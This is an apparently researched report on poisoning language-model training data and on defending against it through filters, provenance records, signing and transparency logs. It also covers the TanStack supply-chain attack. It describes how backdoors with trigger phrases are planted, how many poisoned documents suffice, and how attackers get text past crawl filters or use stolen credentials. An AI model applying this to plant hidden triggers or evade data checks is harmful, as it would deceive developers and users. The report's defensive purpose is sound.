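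An older copy of the same page can sometimes serve as the reference. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing copies from successive crawls and treating a page as riskier if new user comments have appeared between them. But a newly published page has no older copy, and honest sites rewrite their pages too. The agencies repeat a warning from Carlini and colleagues that there is "no realistic bound" on how much a page may change between versions, so even a complete rewrite isn't much evidence of an attack.

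The danger from a page that was malicious from the start depends on how much such material an attacker needs and whether a method other than comparison can detect or exclude it.

### The 250-document study

The best-known estimate comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught each model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

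The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed. If the number of documents matters more than the share, larger datasets don't protect a model, and they give an attacker more places to publish.

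The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another test, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and does limited harm. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. They didn't test whether the effect of poisoned pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past a crawler and a series of filters.

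Graf and colleagues estimated how often text would reach a training dataset if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They simulated this on archived Common Crawl pages, replacing existing comments with their own text and running the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates give a 0.13 per cent chance that a randomly chosen page would carry the text into the finished dataset.

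At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to insert 250 documents, which is a lot for a person but not for software. The estimated rate may be too high, because many sites block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't show. The same method ruled out online advertising as a route, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load, so their text never reaches the archive.

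### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later experiments suggest that 250 isn't a general threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, where a trigger makes a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a poisoned web dataset, then post-trained them on clean data.

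The behaviour survived when 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or roughly half a million documents, was poisoned. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model produced the command in about half of all attempts, and for 92.7 per cent of the test requests it did so at least once in 32 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five models the researchers trained ever produced the command. With 2,500 and the weaker trigger, the largest model produced it at least once for 1.4 per cent of requests. The researchers trained only one model for each of these smaller amounts, so the low figures are rough.

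These results show that clean post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, which answers one of the questions Souly and colleagues left open. They also support the suspicion that complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) challenges the idea that only the number of poisoned examples matters, at least in fine-tuning. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to answer "Michael" in German when its training data contained 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones. With 400 poisoned examples, it didn't learn this at all. Adding clean data to the 500 poisoned examples weakened the effect once each training batch contained, on average, fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, however, adding as many as 400,000 clean ones didn't remove it. Clean data could even help the attacker, because training on poisoned examples alone often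 failed to produce the behaviour.

The NSA and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. That may work when the number of poisoned examples is just above the minimum an attacker needs. But a developer who doesn't know how many there are can't tell how much clean data would be enough, or whether adding it would help the attacker.

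An attacker might want to change the opinions a model expresses instead of planting a hidden trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

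In these experiments, larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning gives a model plenty of practice answering general questions but none responding to a rare trigger. The models in both studies were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend is certain to hold at that scale.

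Making a model worse at everything seems to require far more poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data, ε, grew. This decline roughly followed a power law, *C*ε*ᵃ*, where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Under such a law, the damage depends on the poisoned share, so a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm as the dataset grows.

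Post-training datasets are smaller than web crawls, and developers often download them from public collections. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run malicious code on a user's machine. Whoever publishes a poisoned dataset can sign it with a valid key.

### Campaigns against AI crawlers

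Some people now publish material specifically to spoil training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online movement that hopes to make AI models less useful by feeding them bad information. One of its tools is Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty code and text. Website owners can set up their servers to send this material to an AI company's crawler instead of the real page. Other tools, called tarpits, mainly waste a crawler's time by leading it through an endless series of generated pages.

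Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked whether malicious content reaches training data. They read a sample of 322 documents from Poison Fountain and found errors in 68 per cent, including invented facts, misused programming tools and broken logic. They then searched the monthly Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026 for pages from addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. They found 564 distinct documents from three of these addresses: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built, and only 14 from Poison Fountain.

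The researchers searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, an English web dataset, and found one page of Nepenthes text. The page had passed FineWeb's filters even though its sentences made no sense together.

The material does get in, but there is no evidence yet that it has changed a model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on it. The 250-document result is hard to apply here, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain produces a different mistake each time. If the movement aims to make models worse in general, the work of Halder and colleagues suggests that a few hundred pages among billions will achieve very little. The main uncertainty is about commercial crawlers, whose operators don't publish what they collect. Website owners may be serving these crawlers far more of this material than Common Crawl receives.

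The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda, is a better-known case of suspected targeting. Analysts suspect that its operators want to reach chatbots as well as human readers. If a chatbot repeats one of the network's claims, it may have learned the claim in training or found the article through a web search while answering.

A chatbot's answer with search switched on doesn't prove that propaganda has affected its training. The chatbot may have retrieved a page when somebody asked the question, which doesn't alter the model. One page may be enough to produce a false answer if it ranks highly for the question. That problem ends when the search service drops the page, but an effect of training remains. A researcher can begin to distinguish the effects of search and training by asking the question again with search switched off, and by putting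 it to a model trained before the page appeared.

### Trusted sources

A developer could accept pages only from approved publishers. Attestation helps here because a signature can show that an article came from the publisher whose name it carries. The NSA and its partners recommend using authoritative sources where possible, but they call decisions about which domains to trust in web crawls "ad-hoc and insufficient".

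A trusted site can carry text from strangers. A newspaper may check its articles carefully but let anyone with an email address comment on them. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, or filtering them separately from the main text. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept posts from people without an account. If a developer used only a random half of these pages, an attacker would need about twice as many posts to get the same number into the dataset. The drawback is the loss of useful discussion, including the answers people give one another on forums.

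A strict list would also leave very little text. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Olmo 3's training data, according to Graf and colleagues. A developer who wants trillions of tokens needs a vast number of sites, and nobody can investigate the owners of all 33 million domains in a single Common Crawl archive.

Small and anonymous publishers would lose the most. A national newspaper can prove its identity and pay someone to manage its signatures. A retired lighthouse keeper who blogs about one lighthouse probably can't, even if the blog is the best source on the subject. Some writers, such as dissidents and whistleblowers, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Excluding small and anonymous publishers would make models worse on subjects that larger publishers ignore.

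Graf and colleagues point out that poison can more easily saturate a language with little text online, so its speakers need more protection. A list of established publishers would protect them less, because smaller languages have fewer such publishers.

### Agreement between sites

For web crawls, NSA and its partners prefer to check whether different websites agree. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many sites. If the rule required five, an attacker would need to control five sites instead of one to attach a false caption to the lighthouse photograph.

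Checking whether sources agree is easier for pictures than for text. Many websites may show the same photograph with similar captions, but two accurate articles about the same lighthouse rarely share a paragraph. Software would have to extract and compare the articles' claims, which is much harder than comparing files. The developer would also have to count the copies before removing duplicates. In Olmo 3's pipeline, removing exact copies cut the number of documents by two thirds, so a count made afterwards would miss most of the agreement.

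The sites must also be independent, which is hard to tell from their domain names because one person can register ten domains. A network that republishes the same articles on many sites would look like widespread agreement, and so would an identical comment posted under articles on hundreds of unrelated sites. Signatures could help group sites that share a known owner, but an attacker can use a different key for each site.

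Such a rule also removes anything that appears only once, including most local news, original research and personal photographs, however accurate. It would keep common mistakes, since many sites repeat them.

### Filters

Of these defences, only filters examine the content itself. But common filters look for signs of low quality, such as repeated lines or too few complete sentences. To test whether these filters also remove deliberate errors, Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output and genuine material through four public filtering pipelines.

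| Pipeline | Material | Poison Fountain output kept | Genuine material kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Technical text | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| C4 | Technical text | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| DCLM-baseline | Technical text | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| StarCoder2 | Computer code | 93.6% | 95.0% |

The pipelines differ greatly in how much they keep, but none keeps genuine material at a much higher rate than faulty material. FineWeb's filters kept the faulty text far more often than real technical documentation. Most of the text the pipelines removed failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, which does not test whether the text is true. For code, filtering barely changed the share of documents with errors, which stayed at about two thirds.

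The researchers ran three published poisoning attacks through the same filters, and each time the poisoned version survived about as often as the clean one, with rates differing by at most 6.4 percentage points. Graf and colleagues also found only a small difference, with 5.5 per cent of pages passing the filters when they contained the inserted comments and 7.2 per cent when they contained the original ones.

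Better filters would have to check whether the content is correct. Zhang and colleagues recommend running code, confirming that the software components it calls exist, and verifying factual claims. This is slow and not yet reliable. When they asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

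Even a good filter would discard many honest pages and miss some poison at this scale. A filter that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of honest pages would delete 97 million of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents. If a filter caught 90 per cent of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to place 2,500, which is ten times the work but still possible.

Some poisoned data may contain nothing a filter can detect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes a poisoning method that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including paraphrasing every example with another model. The paper recommends examining the trained model as well as the data.

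NSA and its partners call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and say it isn't yet practical to prescribe exact methods. They ask developers to attest to the filters they use and, ideally, to publish test results. Customers could then compare developers, and a result like the one for FineWeb would be worth knowing before relying on the data. The agencies also advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until there is a better basis for trust. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, since most of their text comes from the web.

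### Tracing poison after its discovery

Suppose a reader reports that a website's history of a lighthouse is false and contains what looks like a trigger phrase. A developer with good provenance records can look up which datasets include the page and which models trained on them, then remove the page from the next version of each dataset. Without records, the developer would have to search every dataset for the page, if copies of the datasets still exist.

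Zhang and colleagues showed where the Nepenthes page in FineWeb came from by matching its timestamp, to the second, with a Common Crawl record. FineWeb's curators had kept the timestamp for every document. If the curators had published only the text, the researchers could not have traced the page.

To trace poison reliably, a developer needs to record at least each document's digest, address and collection date, and the training runs that used it. At 32 bytes each, the digests for 9.7 billion documents would fill about 310 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the documents themselves take up. It is harder to keep the rest of the record complete as the data passes through a pipeline.

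Removing duplicates, for example, can make malicious content harder to trace. If ten sites published the false history, the pipeline may keep one copy and discard nine. A later report of one of the other nine addresses will find no match unless the record lists all ten. The same applies to near copies, which also have different digests.

Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rephrasing removed the more artificial kinds of poison, but about two thirds of the misleading claims in their ordinary-looking text survived. A rephrased page has a new digest and perhaps no words in common with the original, so only a record that links the two can show where a misleading claim came from.

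Searching by content fails against a service like Poison Fountain, which generates new text for every request. Searching by address works if investigators know which sites used the service, but many owners won't say so, and their other pages may be good. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch the forums where people discuss these tools. All three addresses they found in Common Crawl came from such posts.

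A full list of documents may also contain private information, or reveal more about a dataset than its owner wants competitors to know. In May 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released a prototype of *Datasig*, a tool that creates a smaller fingerprint so people can compare two datasets without seeing either. It hashes every item, then uses MinHash, the method for finding near copies, to reduce the dataset to 400 values. It can then estimate how much two datasets overlap by comparing their values.

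In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, the company compared the training set with half of itself and estimated the overlap at 52.5 per cent, when the true figure was 50 per cent. That is accurate enough to show that two models learned from largely the same data and may share its problems, but far too coarse to detect 250 documents among billions. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of values, so reducing it from 5 per cent to 0.001 per cent would take about ten billion values. It would be simpler to keep an exact digest for every document in Olmo 3's data.

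All of this depends on somebody finding the poison, and a poisoned model shows few signs of it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

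### Removing what a model has learned

Deleting a malicious page from a dataset protects future models but doesn't repair a model already trained on it. Graf and colleagues warn that repair may require retraining the model from scratch. That is a nuisance for a small fine-tuning run, but for a large model it means repeating the most expensive part of development, perhaps because of a few hundred pages that may have had no effect.

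Tracing can help a developer decide whether that is necessary. The malicious pages often show what the attacker was trying to teach, and sometimes the trigger itself, so the developer can test for that behaviour in each affected model. Without those pages, a developer who suspects a backdoor would have to guess the trigger.

Further training on clean data is a cheaper but uncertain repair. When Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. The rate depended on how the poison had originally been mixed into the data, and they couldn't predict it. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived three stages of clean post-training. A developer who relies on this repair must therefore keep testing for the known trigger, and may miss others that the same attacker planted elsewhere.

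A recall also has to reach developers outside the company, who may have built products on the affected model or used its output to train new models. NSA and its partners want the makers of such models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. That certificate would cover only what people had discovered by the date it was issued. If the maker also signed a list of document digests, customers could check the list whenever someone reported a new malicious page, without relying on the maker to tell them.

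## What if the signer or the build pipeline is compromised?

A signed list of digests helps customers only if the curator meant to sign it. An attacker who takes over the curator's account, or the machines that build the dataset, can release poisoned data with a valid signature. An attacker did this to an open-source software project in May 2026.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a collection of free JavaScript libraries that developers install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The malware stole credentials from computers that installed it, then republished other packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the French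 AI company Mistral.

Tanner Linsley explains in TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) that an attacker got malicious code into the project's automated release process and used it to publish packages under that process's identity, without stealing an npm password or forging a signature. The packages therefore came with valid SLSA provenance, signed through Sigstore.

The attestations correctly listed the machine type, the repository and the release workflow (the script that builds and publishes the packages). They could not show that a stranger's code was running inside that workflow. They also gave no sign that the project's tests had failed, or that the workflow had skipped its publishing step and the malware had uploaded the packages. A user who compared the provenance with the expected repository and workflow would have found that both matched.

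According to the postmortem, outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, though its timeline puts the first public report at around 19:50, 24 to 30 minutes after the packages appeared. TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from these outsiders. Linsley thinks the project was lucky because the malware broke the tests, which drew attention to it. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

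Removing the packages was slower. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove them. This added hours during which people could still install the malware.

### The dispute over SLSA levels

Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, the security company that detected the attack, reported that the packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest level. SLSA's maintainers (SLSA, 2026) replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate jobs from one another or from the signing identity. The attacker exploited both gaps, and a true Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack.

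That answers the criticism that Level 3 failed. But a security company had mistaken one level for the other, and ordinary users are unlikely to do better. SLSA advises users to check which level a build platform actually meets.

SLSA also concedes that Level 3 doesn't check whether the source code or build settings are safe. The faulty setting that first let the attacker in was outside its scope. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* counts the same type of setting as the root cause of five attacks, tied for the most of any cause. SLSA writes that once hostile code runs inside a trusted workflow, "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended".

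Moving to Level 3 also changes whom users have to trust. GitHub's current method requires developers to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so an attacker who controlled the shared workflow could compromise every project that relies on it.

An alarm for packages published by failed workflow runs would have caught the TanStack attack within minutes, according to SLSA. Standard verification tools don't check for this, and the alarm wouldn't catch an attacker who let the tests pass.

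### The same attack on a dataset

Suppose a curator filters an archived crawl on rented machines. The filtering script installs a software package that an attacker has compromised, and the package adds 250 pages about lighthouses, each with a hidden trigger phrase. The filtering job then automatically hashes and signs its output. The provenance correctly names the archive, the script and the platform, and every check succeeds.

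A hijacked curator account could have the same result if the account can start the signing job or sign files directly.

People would probably take much longer to notice poisoned data than they did to notice the TanStack malware. Security companies scan new npm packages as they appear, and malware has to do something when it runs, such as stealing a password, whereas a poisoned document does nothing until a model trains on it. The TanStack malware was also easier to spot because it was an unexplained 2.3-megabyte file in a small package. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would take up roughly two megabytes, but they would be mixed in with billions of other documents.

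The published accounts of the TanStack attack don't describe any poisoned dataset with a valid signature. Tools for signing datasets were still in preparation in mid-2026, so attackers have had few signed datasets to target. After an AI-driven break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets.

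### Working credentials inside public datasets

Attackers can sometimes get a curator's credentials without breaking in, because some are in public training data. The company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, across 187 million files, and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*).

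Most of them have no obvious connection to dataset publishing. They include database logins, keys for sending email and keys for cloud accounts. But some let the holder change software, models or datasets that other people download:

| Credential | Number found | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub token | 318 | Upload packaged software |
| Hugging Face token with write access | 237 | Change files that the account can edit |
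| GitHub token with full write access | 223 | Change source code |
| GitHub token for workflows | 130 | Change the instructions for automated builds |
| GitHub token for packages | 110 | Publish software packages |
| Hugging Face administrator token | 70 | Manage an organisation's account |

The GitHub categories overlap, since the company found 349 working GitHub tokens in all. It found no working tokens for npm or PyPI.

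Signing limits the damage from some of these stolen credentials. If an attacker uses a stolen Hugging Face token to replace a dataset, but the curator signs with a separate account, the attacker can't produce the expected signature, and users who require it will reject the new files. A stolen GitHub workflow token is more dangerous when the curator's signing identity is the workflow itself, because the attacker can change what the workflow does and have it sign the result. Ayrey doesn't say how many of the tokens belonged to people who maintain widely used datasets, so the number of models at risk is unknown.

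The owner of a leaked credential has to cancel it, because nobody can reliably find and delete every copy. For example, someone pasted a working Amazon cloud key into a chatbot, the conversation became part of the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M, and about 18 copies ended up in other datasets.

### Accounts that change hands

A signature identifies an account, and someone else can take over that account. In Sigstore, a certificate may bind a signing key to an email address. If the domain of the curator's email address lapses, whoever buys it can receive mail sent to that address. The buyer might then reset the password on the curator's dataset account or pass the login check for a signing certificate. This could let the buyer sign a new version of the whole dataset, which is far worse than replacing the images hosted on that domain.

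This has happened with software. In 2022, an attacker bought the lapsed domain behind a maintainer's email address and used it to take over ctx, a package on PyPI. In 2025, PyPI began checking for expired domains and withdrawing the "verified" status of email addresses that use them, to stop the domains' new owners from resetting account passwords.

Names on model hubs can also pass to new owners. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025 that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and publish a different model at the old address. Programs that fetched the model by name would then get the new one. Google responded by scanning its own model catalogue for entries whose original owners had disappeared. Datasets fetched by name have the same weakness.

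Developers can record the dataset's digest along with its name, so that their software rejects different files from a new account holder. The recorded digest doesn't help them judge a new version, which is supposed to have a different digest. For new versions, the hub could retire old names permanently, or the signature could refer to an account number that the hub never reuses.

Other defences make accounts harder to steal. Datadog Security Labs summarise the advice to npm maintainers as requiring a second login step for publishing, preferably WebAuthn (a login standard designed to resist phishing), and replacing stored tokens with "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts releases directly from a project's workflow. TanStack already used trusted publishing, so there was no stored npm token to steal, but any code in the workflow could publish without a person's approval.

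### Approval by several people

Requiring two people to approve each release would make a single stolen account much less useful. TanStack had seven maintainers on npm, and each is a separate target for credential theft in the postmortem's account. If each account independently had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one being compromised would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8 per cent. That would be enough for an attacker to publish if any maintainer could do so alone. If publishing took two accounts, the attacker's chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent.

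The real improvement would be smaller, because compromises aren't independent. Colleagues often install the same software, so a worm that reaches one of them may reach several.

The approval also has to happen outside the pipeline. The malware in the TanStack attack bypassed the workflow's publishing step and contacted npm directly, so an approval request inside that step wouldn't have stopped it. The registry would have to hold the release until a second person confirmed it.

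A dataset curator could adopt this rule easily, since even a large dataset has few releases a year. Deciding what the second person should check is harder, because nobody can read billions of documents. An approver could confirm that the team intended to publish, that the filtering code had passed review, and that the number of documents looked reasonable. These checks would stop an unplanned release but would probably miss 250 extra pages in a planned one.

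An outside institution could act as the second signer to guard against a dishonest curator, but its signature would add little protection unless it had checked the data independently.

### Independent rebuilders

The outside institution could do this by rebuilding the dataset from the same archive. SLSA recommends the equivalent for software because a rebuilder doesn't share the original pipeline's machines. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would have differed from the malicious versions, and anyone who installed the rebuilder's copies would have avoided the malware.

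In the lighthouse example, though, the malicious code came from a package that the filtering script installs. If the rebuilder installs the same version, its output will contain the same 250 pages. The rebuilder would need to use older or separately reviewed versions of the script's dependencies and work out whether each difference came from an attack or from an ordinary software update.

### Revoking keys and releases

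The owner of a stolen long-lived signing key can revoke it by announcing that nobody should trust it any more. TanStack had no such key to revoke. The stolen token was temporary, and the identity belonged to a release process that the project still needed. The signatures on the 84 malicious versions remained mathematically valid.

Users instead needed a list of bad versions, which the advisory provided along with instructions to return to versions published before 19:00 UTC on 11 May. A transparency log makes such a cut-off more reliable, because each entry has a date that an attacker can't easily change. Without one, someone who stole a long-lived key could sign a file today and claim to have signed it last year.

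A dataset curator may not know how far back to withdraw releases. If a filtering job had contained malicious code for an unknown number of months, the cautious choice would be to withdraw every release from the past year or more, including clean ones.

In the TanStack attack, the malware punished victims who revoked their stolen token, so it was safer to clean the computer first, according to Jha in *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages*. The consequences can also continue after the packages are removed. Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the attack on 11 May, later suffered a ransom incident, and outside investigators started work on 1 June.

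Since then, GitHub has added a way for users to revoke their own credentials during an incident. Its update tool, Dependabot, now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it to a project, except for security fixes. Three days would have been more than enough in the TanStack case, where outsiders reported the problem within half an hour. A similar delay for new dataset releases would have little downside, but it would help only if somebody examined the data during the wait.

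### Public logs of dataset entries

Carlini and colleagues propose hash checks and timing defences that depend on curators being honest and giving everyone the same data. To reduce the need for that trust, they suggest publishing dataset entries in a transparency log, modelled on Certificate Transparency. That system publicly logs the certificates that websites use for encryption, so a site's owner can discover a certificate that somebody else obtained in the site's name.

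For an index dataset, the log would record each entry's address, caption and hash. If a laboratory accepted only logged entries, a dishonest curator who gave it a different hash for the lighthouse picture would have to log that hash too. Anyone who looked up the picture's address would then find two conflicting hashes.

The curator might persuade the log's operator to show the laboratory a different log from the one other users see. *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable records of chatbot conversations, explains how existing logs make this detectable. The operator signs the root of a Merkle tree that covers the whole log. As the log grows, the operator can prove that each new version only adds entries to the old one. No such proof can connect two logs with conflicting histories. The laboratory and another user can therefore discover the deception, but only if they compare the roots they received.

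They would also want to know which entry differed. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) proposes hashing a table by its columns and rows instead of splitting the file into equal-sized blocks. A failed check then points to a particular caption, whereas an ordinary tree gives only a block number. Spoczynski and colleagues also link datasets by including the root of an earlier dataset's tree in the root of any dataset derived from it, so a user of the later dataset could detect a change to the earlier one.

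However, a log that never deletes anything is poorly suited to storing web addresses. LAION had to remove links to suspected child abuse material from its dataset, and a public log of full entries would have kept those links available. A log could store only digests of the entries, but outsiders would then need a copy of the dataset to see what each digest referred to.

If a dishonest curator put the same poisoned picture in every copy, the log would contain no conflict for anyone to find. The curator couldn't later deny publishing the picture, which would help an investigator once someone had identified it as poison. Until then, the log would be useful only if people examined the entries, as security companies already do with new npm packages.

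## What does attestation cost, and who has adopted it?

Hashing and signing web datasets takes little computation. The larger burdens are staff time, discarded data and legal risk, and they often fall on people who gain little from the protection. That helps explain why so few curators had signed their training data by late 2026.

### Hashing and storing

LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, lists about 2.3 billion images. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so digests for all of them would take up about 74 gigabytes, small enough to store on a phone.

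CommonPool's 12.8 billion digests take up about 410 gigabytes, while its images take up 450 terabytes, roughly 1,100 times as much. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists a starting price of $12 a month per extra terabyte of public storage, in plans of up to 50 terabytes. At that rate, storing the digests would cost about $5 a month and storing the images $5,400.

The extra spending provides more protection if the curator distributes stored copies, because nobody has to return to the original websites and dead links and new domain owners no longer matter. But the curator is then responsible for copying other people's pictures, a risk that an index dataset leaves with its users.

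Computing the digests also takes little processor time. Ayrey and colleagues searched 7.6 petabytes of public Hugging Face datasets for credentials. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte per second would need 88 days to hash all of that data, and 88 such cores would need one day.

Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model, with the slowest hash function they tested. That is about 330 megabytes per second. At that speed, hashing the 7.6 petabytes would take 265 days on one core, or about four days on a 64-core machine like theirs. If a core rents for five cents an hour, the job would cost about $320.

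SHA-256 is usually faster than this because modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for it. Sigstore lists times of about two seconds for a 14-gigabyte model, or 7 gigabytes per second, probably with several cores working at once. At that rate, the 7.6 petabytes would take less than two weeks.

Reading the data can take longer than hashing it. Downloading 7.6 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 70 days. It is therefore most efficient to hash each file during the download, as img2dataset does, when the software already has it in memory.

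### Checking data each time it loads

Checking files at download doesn't protect them from being altered later by someone with access to a company's storage. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models. They argue for checking datasets and models every time a computer loads them, and built a system called Sentry to make this practical.

Sentry computes hashes on the GPU, which is faster than using the CPU and works with newer storage systems that send data straight to the GPU.

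Training software usually shuffles the examples and may mix several sources in one batch. An ordinary hash of a whole dataset depends on the order of its contents, so it is no use for checking shuffled data. Sentry uses a lattice hash instead, which works by addition. It hashes each example into a 64-byte digest and treats the digest as a row of 32 numbers, each 16 bits long. It then adds the rows together, position by position, and drops anything that overflows 16 bits. If *h*(*M*ᵢ) is the digest of example *i*, the digest of a dataset with *k* examples is

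*h*(*M*₁) + *h*(*M*₂) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ), modulo 2¹⁶ in each position.

Sentry keeps a running total of the digests from each source as the batches pass through, then compares it with the total that the source's provider signed. The order in which the digests are added doesn't affect the total. A curator who removes a picture can subtract its digest without rehashing the others.

The comparison happens only after the GPU has processed the whole dataset. If the comparison fails, the model has already trained on the altered data, and the developer may have to discard that work.

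Sentry's short digests are a more serious weakness. An attacker who can replace many examples might find a combination whose digests add up to the right total. Facebook's version of the lattice hash, which Sentry adapts, normally uses digests of about two kilobytes to make this impractical. Sentry's digests are 1/32 as long, which probably removes much of that protection.

Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on 50,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 40,000 short texts from HellaSwag. With 32 examples in each batch, authentication took 13 per cent of the time needed to load and prepare the images and 5 per cent for the texts. On an ordinary processor, the same checks took 41 per cent for the images and 76 per cent for the texts. Raising the number of signed sources from 1 to 128 made authentication 15 per cent slower.

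Storing a digest and a source label with every example added 6.5 per cent to the size of CIFAR-10 and 5 per cent to HellaSwag. A 64-byte digest would add only 0.2 per cent to ordinary web images, which average about 35 kilobytes in CommonPool.

To hash a model, Sentry divides the weights into blocks, hashes many blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. Using SHA-3 on a GPU, it hashed GPT2-XL 269 times as fast as a CPU did. With SHA-256, which CPUs handle well, the same GPU was at most 30 times as fast.

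These results and the preliminary figure of less than 8 per cent for Atlas suggest that routine checking is practical. But CIFAR-10 and HellaSwag are tiny compared with a web dataset, and Sentry relies on providers to sign good data.

### One signature or billions

A curator could sign a single digest for a whole dataset or a separate record for every example. A single digest takes less work, but it doesn't suit an index dataset. About a fifth of the CommonPool images sampled in 2025 failed to download, so no user could rebuild the exact collection that the curator had hashed. Their digest would never match the signed one, and the mismatch wouldn't show which image had changed.

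Signing every example separately solves that problem but takes a lot of storage and time. In Sentry, a signed record with one digest is 558 bytes and takes about 9 milliseconds to sign. Records for all of LAION-2B-en would fill 1.3 terabytes, and one GPU would need 238 days to sign them one after another.

A signed list of hashes avoids both problems. CoSAI recommends this for models. The producer hashes each file, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once. Software can hash the files in parallel, and users can check only the ones they need. For LAION-2B-en, the manifest would contain 74 gigabytes of digests and one signature. A Merkle tree would let a user check one picture without downloading the full list. The list would also record every example with little overhead, an option that Google was still considering in 2024.

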